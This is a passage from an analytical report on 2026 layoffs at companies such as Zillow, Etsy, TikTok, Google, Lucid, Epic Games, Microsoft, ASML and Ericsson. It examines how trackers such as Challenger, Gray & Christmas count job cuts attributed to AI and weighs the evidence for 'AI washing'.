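Zillow recorded no restructuring costs in the first quarter, although it had cut about 200 roles in late January. It attributed those cuts to poor performance, so whether they were layoffs is debatable. A tracker that included them would list about 700 people for Zillow instead of 500. McNamara (2026) counts them in *Zillow announces second major round of layoffs this year* and ranks the August cut among the steepest in Zillow's history, though far behind the 25% cut that followed the closure of its home-buying business in 2021.

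Zillow could have afforded to keep the 500 people. It spent $200 million buying back shares in the second quarter, about twice the yearly cost of those jobs, assuming $200,000 each. Investor pressure seems a more likely motive than a cash shortage. By 4 August the share price had fallen more than 47% since the start of the year, and Zillow warned of signs that the housing market would slow in the second half.

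Zillow's layoffs did not reassure investors that week. Its shares fell in after-hours trading on 5 August even though revenue had beaten forecasts, according to Real Estate News' *Zillow beats Q2 forecasts with 18% spike in revenue* (2026). The next day they stood at $33.43, about 64% below their 12-month high, according to share-price data from Google.

### Etsy

McLymore (2026) reported in *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan* that Etsy, an online marketplace for craft goods, was laying off about 220 people under a restructuring plan. At 12% of staff, that implies a workforce of roughly 1,800. Etsy said in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the plan aimed to improve internal coordination and speed up decisions, according to TMTPost's *Etsy将裁员12%推进战略重组，并批准20亿美元回购计划*, a Chinese news item.

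Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said that neither cost cuts nor AI had driven the layoffs, but added that "AI is changing how all of us work" (Howland, 2026, *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220*). The headline of Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven* (2026) included only the denial.

Goyal's two remarks about AI are compatible. A company can reorganise because its teams decide too slowly and also find that AI tools let smaller teams do the same work. But *Etsy cuts 220 jobs to sharpen focus and accelerate growth* (Dunham, 2026) reported that most of the losses were in product and engineering, and AI coding tools have changed that work more than most. This also fits Goyal's account, since product teams decide what a marketplace builds. Etsy's later hiring would be better evidence than its statements. If it soon recruits engineers for different projects, reorganisation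 is the better explanation, but if it keeps releasing products at the same rate with a smaller team, AI may have contributed more than she acknowledged.

Goyal's denial about costs can only refer to Etsy's motive, since any layoff lowers the wage bill. Etsy was not short of money. On the same day, it announced that it might buy back up to $2 billion more of its own shares. If each of the 220 jobs cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $55 million annually, and the full buyback would equal about 36 years of those savings.

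Etsy had also just reported revenue above expectations and raised its outlook for the year, according to Mullick's *Etsy to cut 12% of workforce despite strong quarterly results* (2026). IT-Times' German report *Sparkurs bei Etsy* ("Austerity at Etsy", 2026) instead emphasised that revenue growth was only in single digits. Its reading is plausible, because a company with slow growth can raise its profit by employing fewer people, even if it could easily afford to keep them.

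### TikTok

TikTok's US operator, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, said on 5 August that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 workers, and it notified the state of Tennessee the same day. According to *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026), the layoffs take effect on 5 October. That is 61 days after the notice, just over the legal minimum. Because the whole office is closing, this one notice covers the entire cut, unlike Zillow's notice in Washington.

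Hutchinson, citing the New York Times, described the people affected as moderation staff, who check whether videos break the platform's rules. It is uncertain how many of the 250 employees did that work. TikTok did not list the office's roles in its notice, and Nashville councilmember Terry Vo said only that some of the jobs were related to content moderation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok to close Nashville office, lay off 250 employees* (2026).

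The company said it was closing the office to "streamline our operations and better align our teams for long-term growth". A spokesperson added that the decision was specific to Nashville and would bring teams closer together. This suggests other offices would take over at least some of the work, although the company did not name any. It did not answer questions about whether AI was a factor.

Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) nevertheless presented the closure as an example of AI's growing role in moderation. That inference rests on a trend across social media companies and could be right, but closing a single office also fits an ordinary consolidation. If software had taken over the work, TikTok would have had reason to cut moderators at several sites. Job advertisements or transfer offers at other US offices could help distinguish the two explanations,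 but not conclusively, because a company that needs fewer moderators may also gather the remaining ones in one place.

On 19 August, Bishop (2026) reported in *TikTok cuts 75 jobs in Seattle area, hitting e-commerce teams* that TikTok was also cutting 75 jobs in Bellevue, Washington, mostly in online shopping. These cuts had little to do with moderation, so automated moderation cannot explain all of TikTok's US layoffs.

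In Dublin, which is outside the US operator's remit, TikTok began offering redundancy agreements in mid-August. It planned to create 320 new posts there but expected about 300 workers to leave overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). If the 300 is a net figure, TikTok was ending about 620 existing jobs. Outsiders cannot check the company's reasons against its finances because TikTok's US operator is privately held and, unlike Zillow and Etsy, does not publish quarterly accounts.

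### Google

Google told 52 employees between 8 July and 4 August that they were being laid off, and their jobs end between 6 September and 4 October, according to KIRO 7's *Google lays off 52 employees across several WA locations* (2026). About 21 of them worked in Kirkland, 20 in Seattle and 8 in Redmond, and 3 worked remotely. The layoffs appeared in the news in the first week of August because Google filed its notice with Washington state on 5 August.

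No Google office in the state lost 50 people, so federal law would not have required a notice. Google probably filed one under a state rule or voluntarily. It may have laid people off in small groups from early July and filed only when the 4 August layoffs brought the total above 50, but the published details do not confirm this.

Most of those affected were software engineers. The others included product managers, designers, recruiters and mechatronics engineers, who combine mechanical and electronic design. Google gave no reason for the cuts, but it wrote in the notice that they were permanent and that it was not moving the work out of the state or contracting it out, according to *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state* (Stan, 2026). Google could still have given the work to remaining staff, automated it or dropped it.

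Stan found the timing significant because four of Google's most senior researchers, including Jeff Dean, left the same week to found startups. She wrote that Google was losing the people who built its AI while laying off engineers who ship its products. But Google had begun notifying the 52 employees four weeks earlier, so the events coincided partly because of the filing date. The researchers also resigned, so their departures do little to explain why Google wanted fewer recruiters or designers in Washington.

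Google's earlier layoffs have a stronger link to AI. In June, Google cut jobs in several Google Cloud teams, including its cybersecurity business Mandiant, and cited a shift of resources towards AI, according to Kanchwala's *Google Is Quietly Laying Off Employees From Its Cloud Division*. The number of people affected is unclear. Some of the Washington employees may have been part of the same reorganisation, since Google develops cloud products there, but Google has not said so.

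State notices cover only some of Google's job cuts. LayoffTracker's *Google layoffs in 2026* (2026), a compilation of such notices, listed 129 workers by late August, 77 in California and the 52 in Washington. None of those layoffs took effect between May and August, when jobs cut in June would normally have ended, so the Cloud layoffs were probably too small or too scattered to require notices.

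Google was also reducing its staff through voluntary exits. Since June it had offered exit packages to employees in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, according to *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited Reuters.

### The four cases beside the year's total

The four companies' 1,022 job cuts equal about 0.8% of the Layoffs.fyi count on 6 August. Cognizant's Project Leap involves almost 15 times as many jobs. The four companies still featured prominently in coverage of the milestone, probably because they are well known and their cuts became public as the milestone was attracting attention.

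The cuts at Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google had a larger effect on August's figures than on the year's. Together they would make up about a sixth of the technology job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded that month if the firm counted them all under technology, but it may have put Etsy under retail or Zillow under property.

Mullick included Etsy among 20 major layoffs of 2026, although Amazon's January round was more than 70 times as large. Etsy's inclusion makes more sense relative to company size, since Etsy cut a larger share of its workforce than Meta did in May or Amazon did in January.

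The four companies are also a poor sample for judging how often employers blame AI for job cuts. A cut is AI-attributed if the employer, or a tracker reading its statement, names AI as a reason. Under a strict reading of the employers' own reasons, none of the 1,022 cuts meets that definition. Oracle did name AI as a reason, and its headcount fell by about 20 times that number in a year.

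## Company cases where the reasons were not AI: Lucid, Epic Games and others

Lucid, Epic Games, Microsoft, ASML and Ericsson announced about 10,600 job cuts in five rounds between January and July 2026. That is ten times as many as Zillow, Etsy, TikTok and Google made public in the first week of August. None of the five gave AI as the reason. Lucid blamed unsold cars, Epic Games blamed a game that was losing players, Microsoft blamed an unprofitable console business, ASML blamed slow management, and Ericsson blamed weak spending on mobile networks.

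### Lucid

Lucid, which makes expensive electric cars in Arizona, cut its workforce twice in the first half of 2026. In February it announced a cut of about 12% of its US workforce, excluding hourly production workers, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 22 June it announced another cut of 18%, this time including production workers and contractors, and ended the second shift at its Arizona factory, according to a second *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

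Neither filing gives the number of people laid off. Bloomberg's *Lucid Cuts Hundreds of Workers in Latest Blow to EV Industry* (2026) estimated the February cut in the hundreds, and Ars Technica's *Lucid lays off 1,500 workers in second big cut of the year* (2026) put the June cut at about 1,500. Both outlets applied the percentages to Lucid's whole workforce, not just its US staff. A tracker that lists 1,500 layoffs for June includes contractors in that count.

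The June cut followed a build-up of unsold cars. Lucid built 4,774 cars and delivered 3,953 in the second quarter, according to its accounts (Lucid, 2026), so its stock grew by 821. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that, after ending the shift, Lucid built 2,954 cars and delivered 3,806 in the third quarter. Its stock therefore shrank by 852, slightly more than it had grown in the second quarter.

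Lucid was also losing money on the cars it did sell. Its second-quarter revenue was $405 million, and the direct cost of those sales was $832 million. Even without $299 million of write-downs on inventory and purchase commitments, the cost would have exceeded revenue by about $127 million. Research, administration and other expenses brought the net loss to $1.03 billion.

The layoffs could not close a gap of that size. Lucid expected the June cut to save $158 million a year, or about $40 million a quarter, but it used $1.48 billion of cash in the second quarter alone. It hoped to free $600 million to $800 million in 2026 by reducing its inventory. It also relied on its main backer, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which increased a loan to Lucid by $1.75 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026).

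Government policy may have weakened demand. An unsigned article, *Lucid Reports $717.7M Q3 Loss on 4,078 Deliveries; Cuts 2025 Output Forecast*, blames softer sales across the industry on the loss of the federal tax credit for electric cars. But Lucid's deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, after the credit had ended, were 19% higher than a year earlier. They fell by about 7% in the third quarter. The accounts provide strong evidence that Lucid built more cars than it could sell, but much weaker evidence that the tax change was the reason.

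### Epic Games

Epic Games, the maker of the online game Fortnite, laid off more than 1,000 people on 24 March. Its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, told staff that people had been playing Fortnite less since 2025 and that Epic was "spending significantly more than we're making" (Epic Games' *Today’s layoffs* (2026)). Epic had also found over $500 million of savings in contracting, marketing and unfilled posts.

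Sweeney did not say what share of the staff Epic was laying off. In its previous large layoff, in 2023, Epic cut 830 people, or 16% of its workforce, according to Engadget's *Epic is laying off more than 1,000 workers*. That would have left about 4,400 employees. The 2026 cut would be about 23% of that number, but Epic may well have hired since 2023.

He also wrote that the layoffs "aren't related to AI", and that if AI made developers more productive, Epic would want as many good ones as possible. Wccftech complained that he barely explained the denial. His argument has a gap, because a company short of money can want more developers and still employ fewer, using AI to make up for some of the lost work.

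Epic's other decisions support Sweeney's claim that AI did not cause the layoffs better than his own argument does. Engadget reported that Epic was shutting down three Fortnite modes, which fits a company dropping work it can't afford. If AI had simply taken over the work, Epic would have had less reason to close them. Sweeney had also sent staff a similar memo in 2023, when AI could do much less programming. In that memo, he wrote that Fortnite's growth came mainly from content whose creators took a large share of the revenue, leaving Epic with lower margins (GamesBeat's *Epic Games lays off over 1,000 employees, citing Fortnite downturn* (2026)). Epic is private and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot check how far its spending exceeded its income.

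### Microsoft and Xbox

On 6 July, Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told employees that the company was eliminating about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its global workforce. Most were in its commercial business and in Xbox, its video game division (*The latest in our company transformation*). Xbox's chief executive, Asha Sharma, told her staff that 1,600 roles would go that day and another 1,600 by the end of the financial year in June 2027 (Insider Gaming, *Asha Sharma’s Full Memo On Xbox Layoffs*). Together, the two rounds cover about 20% of Xbox's workforce, according to GeekWire.

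News agencies disagreed about how many of the 3,200 Xbox job cuts were part of Microsoft's 4,800. Reuters' *Microsoft to cut 4,800 jobs as Xbox overhaul hits 3,200 roles* (2026) included all of them, while the Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026) included only the first 1,600. The second count fits the memos better, since Coleman wrote that Microsoft was eliminating 4,800 roles "today". On that count, Microsoft's total would reach about 6,400, and some of the later cuts could fall in 2027.

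"Our business today is not healthy," Sharma wrote. Comparable businesses had profit margins three to ten times as high. Xbox had invested over $20 billion in games and hardware in five years, excluding its purchase of the publisher Activision Blizzard, yet its annual revenue had fallen by nearly half a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). Technology Magazine's *Why Xbox is Cutting 3,200 Roles & Offloading Four Studios* (2026) reported a 32% fall in hardware sales.

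Sharma's memo also gives evidence of overhiring. The teams that run the Xbox platform had grown by 40% since the current generation of consoles began, a period that includes the pandemic hiring boom, while player numbers and playing time had fallen. Some work passed through as many as 14 layers of management, which Sharma wanted to reduce to five at most.

Earlier acquisitions were another problem. Xbox had bought studios aggressively since 2018, and Sharma conceded that it was "not the best home for every type of studio". Four studios are leaving Xbox, two to become independent and two to join new owners. Employees who go with them will leave Microsoft's headcount without being laid off, much as Dell's headcount may have fallen when it sold Secureworks.

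### ASML and Ericsson

On 28 January 2026, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML proposed cutting about 1,700 jobs, roughly 4% of its staff (Bloomberg's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026)). The company had made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025 and had record orders in the fourth quarter, according to Outlook Business' *ASML to Cut 1,700 Jobs Despite $11.5Bn Profit in 2025*.

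ASML (2026) told employees that it was making the changes "at a moment of strength". Engineers had complained that slow procedures kept them from engineering. ASML planned to create new engineering jobs and assign most engineers to a specific product, which would make some roles unnecessary, mainly in leadership. The 1,700 is a net figure, so more people than that could lose their current roles, with some moving into the new jobs.

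Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, announced about 1,600 job cuts in Sweden on 15 January, about 13% of its staff there. Phone companies had slowed their spending on 5G networks, and Ericsson also faced US import tariffs, according to Reuters' *Ericsson plans to shed 1,600 jobs in Sweden* (2026). Its worldwide headcount had dropped from nearly 100,000 to about 90,000 in three years. Eurofound's restructuring database, which also lists ASML's plan, mentions rising costs due to inflation in its entry for Ericsson's cuts.

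Ericsson (2026) wrote that it would keep looking for savings across the group but would not announce them separately, so its future cuts may be harder to count.

### How to recognise each cause

The table lists signs that can help a reader check a company's explanation. Some appear in the company's accounts, while others depend on what it discloses about the jobs it is cutting.

| Cause | What to look for | Example |
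|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Sales fall or unsold stock grows, and the company produces less | Lucid, Ericsson |
| Losses | Costs exceed revenue, and the company borrows or uses up its cash | Lucid; Epic, by its own account |
| Earlier overhiring | Staff numbers grew for years while sales or customers did not keep up | Xbox's platform teams |
| Management layers | Managers lose most of the jobs while the company hires other staff | ASML |
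| Mergers | The company closes, sells or shrinks businesses it bought, or merges duplicate departments | Xbox's studios |
| Policy | The company reports the cost of a tariff, or sales fall across the industry after a rule changes | Ericsson's tariffs; possibly Lucid |
| Interest rates | Interest costs rise faster than debt, or customers stop buying on credit | No clear example among the five |

The causes often occur together. Xbox had falling revenue, too many staff for its number of players, too many managers, and studios it no longer wanted. Nobody outside Microsoft could sensibly divide the 3,200 job cuts among those four problems. At Lucid, weak demand made the losses worse because unsold cars tied up cash and lost value.

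Lucid's interest costs doubled from $24 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $48 million in the second quarter of 2026. Lucid had also borrowed more, with its debt rising by about $535 million in the first half of 2026 alone, so the increase doesn't by itself show that higher rates were squeezing the company. Interest was less than 5% of its net loss in the second quarter of 2026.

Readers can also compare the stated cause with the jobs cut. Lucid had too many cars and ended a factory shift, and ASML had too much management and cut mainly leadership roles. If ASML had blamed bureaucracy but laid off mostly engineers, its explanation would have been much less convincing.

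### How AI could still have contributed

Coleman wrote that AI was not replacing the roles Microsoft eliminated, but added that it could now automate some everyday tasks. AI could also have influenced the cuts by changing what Microsoft's customers wanted. The commercial business was placing engineers alongside customers to help them adopt new technology faster. If customers were spending more of their budgets on AI, Microsoft may have wanted people with different skills, even though no AI system took over the old jobs.

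Microsoft was also under pressure from investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares had fallen by a double-digit percentage over the past year as investors worried about AI's effect on software and about Microsoft's spending on data centres. That could have made Microsoft less patient with a weak division. Still, Sharma promised that Microsoft would invest as much in Xbox that year as it ever had, so the Xbox cuts don't look like a simple transfer of money to data centres.

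AI may also have affected Xbox by raising its costs. Sharma blamed rising component prices and wrote of a "hardware crisis". Consoles and AI data centres both need memory chips, so the boom in data centre construction may have made consoles more expensive to build. She also described growing competition from small studios as the number of new games soared. AI tools may have helped those studios produce games more cheaply, though she does not make that connection in her memo.

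Weak spending on networks explains Ericsson's job cuts more simply than pressure from its AI-focused rival, Nokia. Ericsson had been reducing its workforce for three years and was taking US market share from Nokia. The evidence for pressure from Nokia is thin. Ericsson's shares lost 3% in 2025, while Nokia's gained more than a fifth as it launched a strategy centred on AI, so investors might have wanted Ericsson to respond.

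ASML is an unusual case because chipmakers ordered more of its machines as companies built AI infrastructure. ASML said rapid growth had made its ways of working slower. The AI boom may therefore have helped create some of the management roles that ASML later cut, although the company was already growing before the boom.

Lucid and Epic would almost certainly have had to cut costs even without AI, since both were spending far more than they earned. AI may have contributed indirectly to the layoffs in the other cases, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as customers cancelling one of Microsoft's older products to pay for AI. Otherwise, almost any layoff at a company whose customers, rivals or investors care about AI could count as an AI layoff.

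## Reasons employers give: how many cuts are attributed to AI

Most trackers avoid that problem by relying on the reasons employers give. US-based employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of the cuts in all industries, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). TradingPlatforms, which counts cuts at tech companies worldwide, had found AI to be a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 job cuts, or 56%, by 8 August, IANS reported.

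Both shares rest on employers' own accounts, and employers who blame AI can mean quite different things.

### What "because of AI" can mean

By attributing job cuts to AI, an employer may mean that AI now does work its staff used to do. *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, gives the example of Salesforce, which cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, believes AI is already reducing customer support work. A company can support such a claim by publishing how many customer questions its software answers without human help.

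Other employers expect AI to do the work later. Visa announced in July that it would cut 7% of its staff as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). Procter & Gamble named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce by 2030. Nobody can yet check whether AI will do those jobs. Meta planned layoffs around AI agents, which then improved more slowly than Zuckerberg had expected.

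Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, falls between these two cases. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". He said the team could already do this, but Block had not finished the tools, so he was apparently reporting some automation and expecting more. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 4,000 cuts were due to each.

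Some employers that attribute cuts to AI mean only that they want to spend the savings on it. In March the software company Atlassian cut 1,600 roles to "self-fund" more spending on AI, The Irish Times reported. Autodesk, which makes design software, said it was redirecting investment towards AI when it cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales. Both statements could be true even if AI did none of the work those employees had done. Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said of April's cuts that AI was replacing "the money for those roles" whether or not it replaced the jobs, according to Blumenfeld. At a company like Meta, the savings pay for little of the AI spending, but they can still be a real motive for the cuts.

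The reason for a layoff matters to the people who lose their jobs because it affects whether those jobs might come back. If software now answers customers' questions, the support jobs are unlikely to return. An employer that cut support staff because it expected software to do their work may have to rehire if the software doesn't work well enough. An employer that cut staff to pay for data centres could hire again once that spending slows, because software hasn't taken over the work.

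A single layoff can also involve all three. A Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times interviewed a former Oracle strategist, under the name Lindsay, who said managers had pressed staff to use AI and were "using us to train something" that would replace them. The article describes Lindsay's role as one of 21,000 that Oracle cut because of increased investment in AI. But 21,000 is how much Oracle's headcount fell in a year, not the number of people it laid off, and AI was only one of several reasons Oracle gave for its cuts.

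### AI-attributed cuts in the United States, month by month

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and it lists each cut under only one reason. In its *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), the cuts listed under all the reasons add up to exactly 529,914, the total for the year so far, so a cut listed under AI cannot also appear under restructuring.

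The table shows AI-attributed cuts in all industries next to technology cuts for any reason. The January to March figures are estimates based on rounded percentages and the quarter's total. The September figure is the November total minus the other months.

| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Share of all cuts | Technology cuts, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 7% | 22,291 |
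| February | about 4,900 | about 10% | 11,039 |
| March | about 15,200 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September | 3,961 | 9% | 10,799 |
| October | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |

April and May account for 42% of the year's AI-attributed cuts, while August, September and October together account for only 6%. AI was the most common reason employers gave every month from March to July, then fell to fourth in August. The monthly figures depend heavily on a few large announcements. Block's 4,000 cuts would make up about four fifths of February's estimated total if the firm listed them under AI.

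The number of cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% from May to October. AI's abilities did not decline with it, so the monthly count is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. Part of the drop came from technology employers announcing fewer cuts overall. But they almost certainly also cited AI for a smaller share of their cuts. Blumenfeld names technology as the main industry citing AI in May, while in October AI could have been the reason for at most 23% of technology's cuts.

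November's increase in cuts attributed to AI came mostly from outside the technology industry. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI were in other industries. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts and insurers 5,711, and the insurer Allstate also named AI as a factor. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of the AI total, since insurers could account for at most 5,711 of those 14,043. If so, many of November's AI-attributed cuts are jobs that Procter & Gamble expects to end over the next four years.

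By November, AI was probably also no longer the most common reason for the year's cuts. At the end of August, it led market and economic conditions by about 11,000 cuts, but employers attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions in November alone. About 12,000 more across September and October would have put that category ahead of AI, and it was the leading reason in both months.

### A change of wording since 2025

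Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025, so the 2026 count was already 160% higher by the end of November. Some of the increase may reflect a change in how employers label the same kind of cut. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has a separate category, "Technological Update", for employers who give new technology as the main reason and only allude to AI. It put 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025. Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), a post on an economics blog, added all of them to the AI total as a generous estimate, raising AI's share of 2025 cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%.

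In the first eight months of 2026, the firm attributed only 1,365 cuts to technological updates. Employers who would have cited new technology vaguely in 2025 may have named AI in 2026. Andy Challenger said companies had swung from hedging to "aggressively citing it". Adding technological updates to the AI total gives about 75,000 cuts in 2025 and at least 143,700 by November 2026. That is an increase of about 92%, compared with 160% for AI alone.

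Two July cases show how fine the distinction can be between cuts that are counted under AI and cuts that aren't. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted Visa's cuts because Visa had mentioned AI directly. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, adopted software from a company called Datavant and then eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed whether treatments were necessary. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but Montefiore did not make clear which product it was using. Challenger therefore listed the 12 jobs as "possibly AI" and left them out of the AI total, although Montefiore's is the more specific case of software taking over particular work.

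### Technology's share of the AI-attributed cuts

The July and August reports list cuts by industry and by reason only in separate tables, so they give no figure for technology cuts attributed to AI.

Based on the monthly totals, technology employers attributed at most 126,910 cuts to AI through November, or 71% of the industry's 178,450. In May, employers in all industries attributed 38,579 cuts to AI, but technology employers announced only 38,242 for any reason, so at least 337 of the AI cuts came from other industries. The same subtraction gives at least 1,103 in July and 14,043 in November. Subtracting these three minimums from the AI total for all industries gives the upper limit.

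The actual share must be lower, because companies in other industries also cited AI. Financial technology companies, which the firm lists separately, announced 5,731 cuts in May and cited AI for most of them. Chemical companies also gave AI as the main reason for their 4,975 cuts through April. But Andy Challenger said in early August that AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector", so technology probably accounted for most of the 112,713 AI-attributed cuts through July. If it accounted for between two thirds and nine tenths of them, AI was the stated reason for roughly 50% to 68% of technology's cuts.

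TradingPlatforms' 56% falls inside that range, so the gap between 21% and 56% may come mostly from the first figure covering all US industries and the second covering only technology. The 21% probably understates how often tech employers blamed AI for layoffs, and the 56% is much too high for the economy as a whole.

### How the counting rule changes the total

Even within one industry, the number of cuts attributed to AI depends on whether AI has to be the main reason and on how much of a layoff a compiler assigns to it. Suppose a company lays off 600 people. Its chief executive blames weak sales and adds that AI tools now answer most customer emails, which made 60 of the jobs unnecessary. A compiler who records only the main reason would attribute none of the cuts to AI. One who counts the jobs AI replaced would attribute 60, and one who counts the whole round whenever an employer mentions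 AI would attribute all 600.

Requiring AI to be the main reason does not always lower the count. If Norbury's chief executive had put AI first and weak sales second, the compiler who uses that rule would have counted all 600 cuts instead of none, even though AI replaced only 60 people.

TradingPlatforms uses the looser test, which requires only that AI was a factor. Its result may depend heavily on Oracle, for which it lists 25,254 cuts. If it attributed all of them to AI, they make up 28% of its AI total. Attributing only half of them to AI would lower AI's share of all cuts from 56% to 48%.

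By 2 October 2026, *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025) included 172,871 AI-related job cuts at just 37 companies that year, about 53,000 more than Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded under AI by the end of September. The list covers employers worldwide, counts whole layoff rounds, and includes multi-year targets in full in the year a company announces them. Almost half of its 2024 total came from the bank Citigroup's target of cutting 20,000 roles.

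Duarte says AI or automation was "directly named as a driver" of every layoff on the list, but the evidence for some entries is thin. For ASML, Duarte cites the company's record orders and its finance chief's remark that it was acting from strength, but neither attributes the layoffs to AI. For Amazon, Duarte counts both rounds but uses a statement Galetti made about the October 2025 round. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, judged that the cuts at both companies did not appear to be due directly to automation. Without ASML and Amazon's January round, Duarte's 2026 total would be about a tenth lower.

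AI-attributed cuts also grew at different rates in the two counts. Duarte's 2026 total was 15% above the 2025 total, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas's US count had more than doubled. Using a looser rule, Duarte had already attributed 150,606 cuts to AI in 2025, nearly three times as many as the US firm, so Duarte's total rose less when employers began to name AI more openly.

### The case for AI washing

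Many economists suspect that employers exaggerate AI's role, a practice known as AI washing. The term usually means presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Zillman writes that Forrester also applies it to companies that lay people off too early because they expect gains from AI. If Dorsey sincerely expected Block's tools to make up for 4,000 people and they don't, Block's layoffs would be AI washing only in Forrester's broader sense.

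The best-known version of the argument comes from the consultancy Oxford Economics, whose *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published on 7 January, concluded that firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy suspected some firms of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI sounds modern and avoids admitting to the mistake of overhiring.

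Oxford Economics also used Challenger, Gray & Christmas's 2025 count, in which employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. The economists thought even the AI figure was more likely too high than too low, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*. By November 2026, AI's share of announced cuts had risen to 21%, so sceptics can no longer argue that employers rarely cite AI. They now have to argue that employers cite it too readily.

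They also argue that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity (output per hour worked) should grow faster, because fewer people would be producing the same output. In most countries, productivity growth had not sped up. This is good evidence against mass replacement across whole economies, but a weak test of the tech layoffs. The 142,393 cuts that US employers attributed to AI in eleven months equal about 8% of the layoffs and discharges in one typical month, so national productivity figures would barely change even if AI had fully replaced all of those workers.

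Companies may also attribute cuts to AI to appeal to investors. Many of the software companies cutting jobs wanted to look like beneficiaries of AI after their share prices fell in an AI-driven sell-off. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that many companies were trying to "impress" investors and that he had seen no compelling evidence of much automation.

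TradingPlatforms analyst Savisheva says markets now treat large layoffs as a sign of discipline if the company presents them as a move towards AI. IANS lists three companies whose shares rose after layoffs. Cisco's rose 17% in after-hours trading, ServiceNow's about 9% over the following week and Monday.com's 2.3%. But ServiceNow had also just passed $1 billion in annual AI contracts, so investors may have been responding to its sales. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. That suggests investors reward companies for announcing a move into AI, but it is weak evidence of how they respond to layoffs.

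A broader Financial Times analysis found that investors did not reliably reward companies for linking job cuts to AI. Fewer than half of the AI-linked job cut announcements in the previous year led to a rise in the share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days after an announcement, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. These results are much more informative than three successful examples, although the sell-off in software shares may explain some of the poor performance. Executives could still have a motive for AI washing if they believe investors will approve.

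### New York's automation question

Employers have less reason to impress anyone when they report layoffs to a state labour department. In March 2025, New York became the first US state to ask employers about automation when they file a WARN notice. They tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then name the technology. A little over a year later, none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review.

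Sceptics can take this as strong support, because if AI were causing many layoffs, at least a few employers should have ticked the box. If automation had contributed to the layoffs at 5% of 160 companies and all of them answered honestly, about eight should have ticked it, and the chance of none doing so would be about 1 in 3,700. At 1% of companies, the chance would be about 1 in 5. So either automation contributed to layoffs at very few of these companies, or some of them did not report it.

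A very low rate is less surprising given that AI-attributed cuts come from a small number of large employers, 37 on Duarte's worldwide list. Most of the period also fell before the spring of 2026, when US employers began to cite AI much more often.

The wording of the question also lets some employers truthfully leave the box empty. A company such as Atlassian, which said it was cutting jobs to fund its investment in AI, could do so because it could cut jobs for that reason without any technology taking over the work. Employers who expect AI to do the work in two or three years might also decide that automation has not yet contributed to their cuts.

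### Reasons to understate AI

Employers may also have avoided the box because ticking it could hurt them. A Bloomberg article quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) warned of a "real reputational risk" in attributing layoffs to AI. Andy Challenger similarly says that naming AI in announcements can please investors but drive away current and future employees.

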